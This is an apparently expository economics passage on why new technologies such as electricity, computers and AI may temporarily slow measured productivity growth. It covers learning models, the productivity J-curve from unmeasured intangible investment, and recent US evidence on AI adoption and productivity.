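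Jovanovic and Rousseau found that electricity spread faster than information technology. They date the start of each era from the year the technology reached 1% adoption in the median sector, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Adoption of electricity stopped accelerating around 1905, after 11 years, and levelled off by 1929. Adoption of information technology kept accelerating until about 1997, 26 years after its start, and had not levelled off by 2003. Electricity also spread more evenly across sectors. Six of the 62 sectors in the computer-era data had more than 5% of their capital in information technology by 1975, while some others did not adopt it seriously until after 1985.

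A weakness of the comparison is that Jovanovic and Rousseau measure electricity by its share of factory horsepower and information technology by its share of the capital stock. Motors could replace nearly all other sources of power, but computers could never replace nearly all buildings and machines, so the levels are a poor guide to relative speed. The shapes of the curves are more informative, and they do suggest that electricity spread faster. Among households, however, personal computers spread about as fast as electric service had.

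Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that falling prices may have made it worthwhile to delay adoption. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper after 1960. A firm that expects a much better computer next year has a reason to wait even if it has no old expertise to protect. Blueprints also keep improving in Atkeson and Kehoe's model, but faster improvement leaves plants with less knowledge to lose and so speeds up adoption in the long run.

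The productivity record is a bigger problem for the model than the adoption curves. In the computer experiment, growth rises from the start, but actual productivity growth fell in the 1970s and did not revive until the mid-1990s. If computers contributed to that lag, they must have done so through something other than the loss of plant-level knowledge.

Atkeson and Kehoe are cautious about the computer experiment because computers may be embodied in the way a firm organises its work rather than in the design of its plants. A firm that reorganises could then lose know-how that it would keep if it only replaced a building, and the delay could be long again. To calibrate such a model, economists would need to know how quickly organisations learn and how much they forget when they restructure, and the 1988 plant data measure neither.

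## Learning on new equipment and investment that statistics miss

Computers may also have slowed productivity growth because people needed time to master them. Hornstein and Krusell built a model of the 1970s slowdown on this idea, and so did Greenwood and Yorukoglu in their paper *1974* (1997). As evidence that such learning matters, Greenwood and Yorukoglu cite a cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, that installed no new machinery between 1836 and 1856 but still raised output per hour by 2.3% a year.

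### Machines that people have not yet mastered

In Hornstein and Krusell's model, equipment in its s-th year of use delivers a fraction T(s) of its potential, where

T(s) = 1 − 0.7^(s−1) × (1 − T(1))

Users close 30% of the remaining gap each year. If T(1) is 0.6, the equipment reaches 72% of its potential in the second year and 90% in the fifth.

Statisticians count new equipment at full value before firms have mastered it. In the model, firms send workers where they add the most output, so with a capital share of 0.3, equipment at 60% of its potential gets only 18% as many workers as the same amount of mastered equipment (0.6^(1/0.3)). When firms buy a lot of new equipment, recorded capital grows faster than usable capital, and measured TFP growth falls.

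In their model, Hornstein and Krusell raise the rate at which equipment improves from 3.2% to 4.1% a year, their estimates for before and after 1973. If new equipment always starts at 80% of its potential, a figure based on a study of new plants, measured TFP growth barely moves and output growth doesn't fall. A clear slowdown appears only if they also cut the starting value to 60%, arguing that more advanced machines fit less well with what a firm already owns and knows. TFP growth then drops from 1% a year to below zero, but the slowdown lasts no more than five years. The level of measured TFP never returns to its old path, ending up about 7% lower at these settings, because people are permanently less familiar with the average machine. Output per worker eventually overtakes its old path because it grows faster in the long run.

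In the American data, this correction adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth in 1973–79. Even with the correction, TFP growth falls from 1.4% a year in 1954–73 to 0.2% in 1973–79, so learning explains less than half of the slowdown.

Unrecorded improvements in quality cause a longer-lasting error. Suppose that quantity has a weight of β in output and quality has a weight of 1 − β, that both require the same mix of capital and labour, and that statisticians record only quantity. Then

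measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − (1 − β) × true output growth

With β at 0.9 and output growing by 2.8% a year, the error is 0.28 percentage points. Faster technical change raises output growth to about 3.2%, but the error only grows to 0.32 points. To get a substantial slowdown, Hornstein and Krusell assume that β also falls to 0.8 over ten years, which permanently doubles the error to 0.64 points. They infer such a shift from the larger share of patents that went to final goods from the mid-1970s, which is a very indirect measure of quality.

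Robert Gordon, whose price data Hornstein and Krusell used, raised several objections in a comment published with their paper. He found that the relative price of equipment fell by 3.5% a year in 1953–70 and 3.4% in 1970–93, periods that the oil shocks did not distort, so equipment may not have been improving any faster after 1970. The quality argument also works only if capital grew faster, but capital per hour grew by 4.0% a year before 1972 and 2.9% after. Finally, a slump caused by learning should end in a recovery, but in revised official data, TFP growth in private business fell from 1.9% a year in 1950–72 to 0.9% in 1972–79 and then to 0.2% in 1979–94. Learning could therefore have contributed to a dip in the mid-1970s but not to the two decades of slow growth.

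Hornstein and Krusell warn that the size of the slowdown depends on parameters economists know little about, especially the speed of learning and the importance of quality. They write that their low confidence in these values "prevents us from claiming either success or failure".

### Skilled workers and slow adoption

Greenwood and Yorukoglu's model produces a much longer slowdown. Plants learn only if they hire skilled workers to get the new technology running, and owners can wait before adopting it. A plant's productivity, μ, is a fraction of its potential and changes every four years according to

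next μ = (1 − κ) × μ + θ × (1 − μ) × e^φ

where e is the amount of skilled labour that the plant assigns to learning. Greenwood and Yorukoglu set κ at 0.2, θ at 1 and φ at 0.3. A plant with no skilled workers on this task loses a fifth of its productivity every four years. Doubling their number raises the gain from learning by only 23% (2^0.3 = 1.23), and the gain shrinks as the plant approaches its potential. A plant also starts with less knowledge if few others use the technology, which gives owners a reason to let others go first.

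In the main experiment, a new technology raises the annual rate of equipment improvement from 3% to 5%, and nobody develops the old technology further.

| Event | Years after the technology arrives |
|---|---|
| The first plants adopt it | 8 |
| Labour productivity growth recovers | about 20 |
| Half of plants use it | about 24 |
| The level of labour productivity regains its old trend | about 40 |

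Skilled workers become scarce during the transition, so the gap between skilled and unskilled wages widens, as it did in the United States after the 1970s.

If the technology arrived in 1974, growth should have recovered in the mid-1990s, and it did. But Greenwood and Yorukoglu did not choose the parameters to fit American data, so the 20 years are an illustration rather than an estimate. The timing also depends on the assumption that the old technology stops improving. When they let it improve by 3% a year, the first plants adopt the new technology only after 12 years. With a 1974 arrival, the slowdown would then start well over a decade too late.

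The predicted return to the old trend did not happen either. A return would have required labour productivity to grow much faster than its pre-1973 rate of 2.8% for about two decades. It grew at roughly 2.8% from 1995 to 2005 and then slowed again.

In the model, firms spend the equivalent of 9% of GDP on learning even before the new technology arrives. National accounts treat this spending as a running cost, although it produces knowledge that lasts for years.

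### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) works out what happens to measured productivity when the accounts leave out intangible investment, which includes spending on training, reorganisation and new business processes. Suppose a firm buys a computer system for $1 million and spends another $2 million on retraining staff and redesigning their jobs. The firm has built assets worth $3 million, but the accounts record only $1 million of investment.

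For each type of capital, I is the quantity firms buy, z is the purchase price per unit, and λ is the value of an installed unit, including the intangible assets that come with it. The multiplier is λ/z, which is 3 in the example. Y is recorded output, g_I is the growth rate of investment, and g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock.

The accounts miss output worth (λ − z)I. As a share of recorded output this is

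m = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y)

Missing this output lowers measured growth by m × g_I. But the accounts also miss the same amount of income from capital, so they give capital too small a weight when they subtract the contribution of inputs. This leaves m × g_K too much in measured TFP growth. Combining the two errors and adding up over all types of capital gives

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = Σ (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

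The invented figures below follow one type of capital as it matures.

| Stage | λ/z | zI/Y | g_I | g_K | Error in measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid build-up | 3 | 2% | 25% | 10% | 0.6 points too low |
| Investment slows down | 3 | 4% | 5% | 10% | 0.4 points too high |
| Balanced growth | 3 | 4% | 5% | 5% | None |

Measured productivity first falls behind true productivity and later catches up, which gives the curve its J shape. At first, firms use workers and machines to build assets that the statistics don't record. Later, those assets help produce recorded output, and the extra output looks like a gain in efficiency.

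Large intangible investment causes an error in measured productivity growth only if it grows at a different rate from the capital stock. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a multiplier of about two to three for research and development, for example, but firms have increased this spending so steadily that the correction to TFP growth is negligible.

### What the stock market can reveal

Nobody records λ directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it by comparing the market values of listed American firms with the assets on their books. In their model, a firm's market value is the sum of its capital stocks, each multiplied by its own λ. A dollar of ordinary assets adds almost exactly a dollar to a firm's value, while a dollar of research capital adds between $1.85 and $2.98, depending on the method. The researchers attribute the excess to unrecorded assets and the cost of installing new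 capital.

They had no comparable firm-level data for software and computer hardware, so in the 2018 version they assumed a multiplier of 10. They based this on an earlier estimate by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang (2002) that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. That estimate had a standard error of about $4, so values from 4 to 20 were plausible. The correction is proportional to the multiplier minus one (λ/z − 1), so a multiplier of 3 would make it less than a quarter as large as a multiplier of 10 does.

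High share prices can have other causes. A firm with little competition earns high profits, and if such firms also buy a lot of software, the method counts their market power as an intangible asset. This undermines the derivation as well as the estimate, since the formula assumes competitive firms. Investors can also be too optimistic. The multiplier for research capital varied widely from year to year along with share prices in general, and firms' real stocks of know-how cannot have changed that quickly. Both problems probably make the multiplier too high. But the method misses know-how that a whole industry shares, because that know-how does not raise the value of one firm over another.

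Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that correcting for intangibles related to hardware and software raised total factor productivity (TFP) 11.3% above its official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. By their estimates, official figures therefore understated TFP growth by an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period.

Unmeasured investment does not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. Correcting for it makes the slowdown larger, because the accounts missed more growth during the boom than after it. In the 2018 version, official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–17, while corrected growth fell from 2.53% to 0.85%.

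### A test in American and British industries

In *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth* (2003), Basu, Fernald and colleagues tested a similar theory without share prices. Firms in the United States and Britain invested heavily in information technology in the 1990s, but in the second half of the decade TFP growth rose in the United States and fell in Britain. If the technology needs unrecorded complementary investment, current IT spending should lower measured TFP growth and past IT spending should raise it.

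American industries fit this pattern. TFP accelerated mainly in industries that used information technology, not those that made it. Industries that had accumulated more information technology in earlier years had stronger TFP growth in the late 1990s, while those adding it fastest at the time had weaker growth. The British results were less clear. Britain's boom came later, so its firms may still have been reorganising when American firms were already benefiting from having done so.

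The opposite signs on past and current investment are good evidence for the theory, because a tendency for well-run industries to buy more computers would not produce this pattern. But the theory does not specify how many years the benefits should take to appear, which makes it easier to find a lag that fits the data.

### Artificial intelligence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked in 2018 whether investment in AI could be hiding growth. US GDP grew by 2.72% a year in 2000–07 and by 2.17% a year in 2010–17. The difference of 0.55 points was equal to $107 billion of GDP in 2017. Companies had invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016, so accounting for the gap would take $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment for each recorded dollar. They considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller. However, $107 billion covers only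 one year of missing growth, and to hide 0.55 points every year, unrecorded investment would have to keep rising by about $107 billion a year. In the revised version of their paper, they called the effects of AI "small but growing".

Better evidence now comes from individual factories. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Plants that used AI more had lower TFP at first, by 1.33% for each standard deviation of their AI index. A second method, meant to isolate the causal effect, gave a loss of about 44%. That figure applies only to plants whose adoption depended on having staff with AI skills, and it is too large to represent the typical adopter.

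Early adopters that survived grew faster later on. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Older plants accounted for much of the initial loss, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

This is a J-curve, but McElheran and colleagues attribute it mainly to real disruption rather than to mismeasurement. Plants held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. The losses therefore look more like those from learning in Hornstein and Krusell's model than like growth that statisticians missed. They may also be weak evidence about today's AI. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants reported using any AI in 2021. ChatGPT did not appear until the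 following year.

National figures show no dip in productivity growth so far. Syverson reports in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that US labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. The acceleration began while AI investment was still small, so AI is unlikely to have started it, though it may be contributing now. Productivity growth has tended to accelerate more in industries that use more AI, but the relationship is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, since its productivity growth accelerated sharply even though it uses little AI.

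The latest data are inconclusive. Productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in that quarter alone was 3.6% at an annual rate, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and revisions can be large. In March 2026 the Bureau raised its estimate of annual growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%, mostly because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated.

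Syverson points out that AI could be having an effect even if measured growth stayed slow, because the J-curve predicts slow growth while firms build up intangibles. Fast growth would also fit the theory, as a later stage of the curve, so national growth rates are a poor test of it.

Comparing industries could provide evidence against the J-curve. With a multiplier of 3 and AI investment at 2% of output, an industry's measured TFP growth should rise by 0.4 points for every 10 points by which the growth of its AI capital exceeds the growth of its AI investment. If investment levelled off in the industries that use AI most, and their measured TFP growth did not rise relative to other industries over the following years, the theory's main prediction would be wrong. It would also count against the theory if firms with a lot of AI capital were worth no more than the recorded cost of their assets.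 Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a technology with no significant intangibles would not count as general-purpose at all, but that definition would shield the theory from counterevidence and leave AI's productivity record unexplained.
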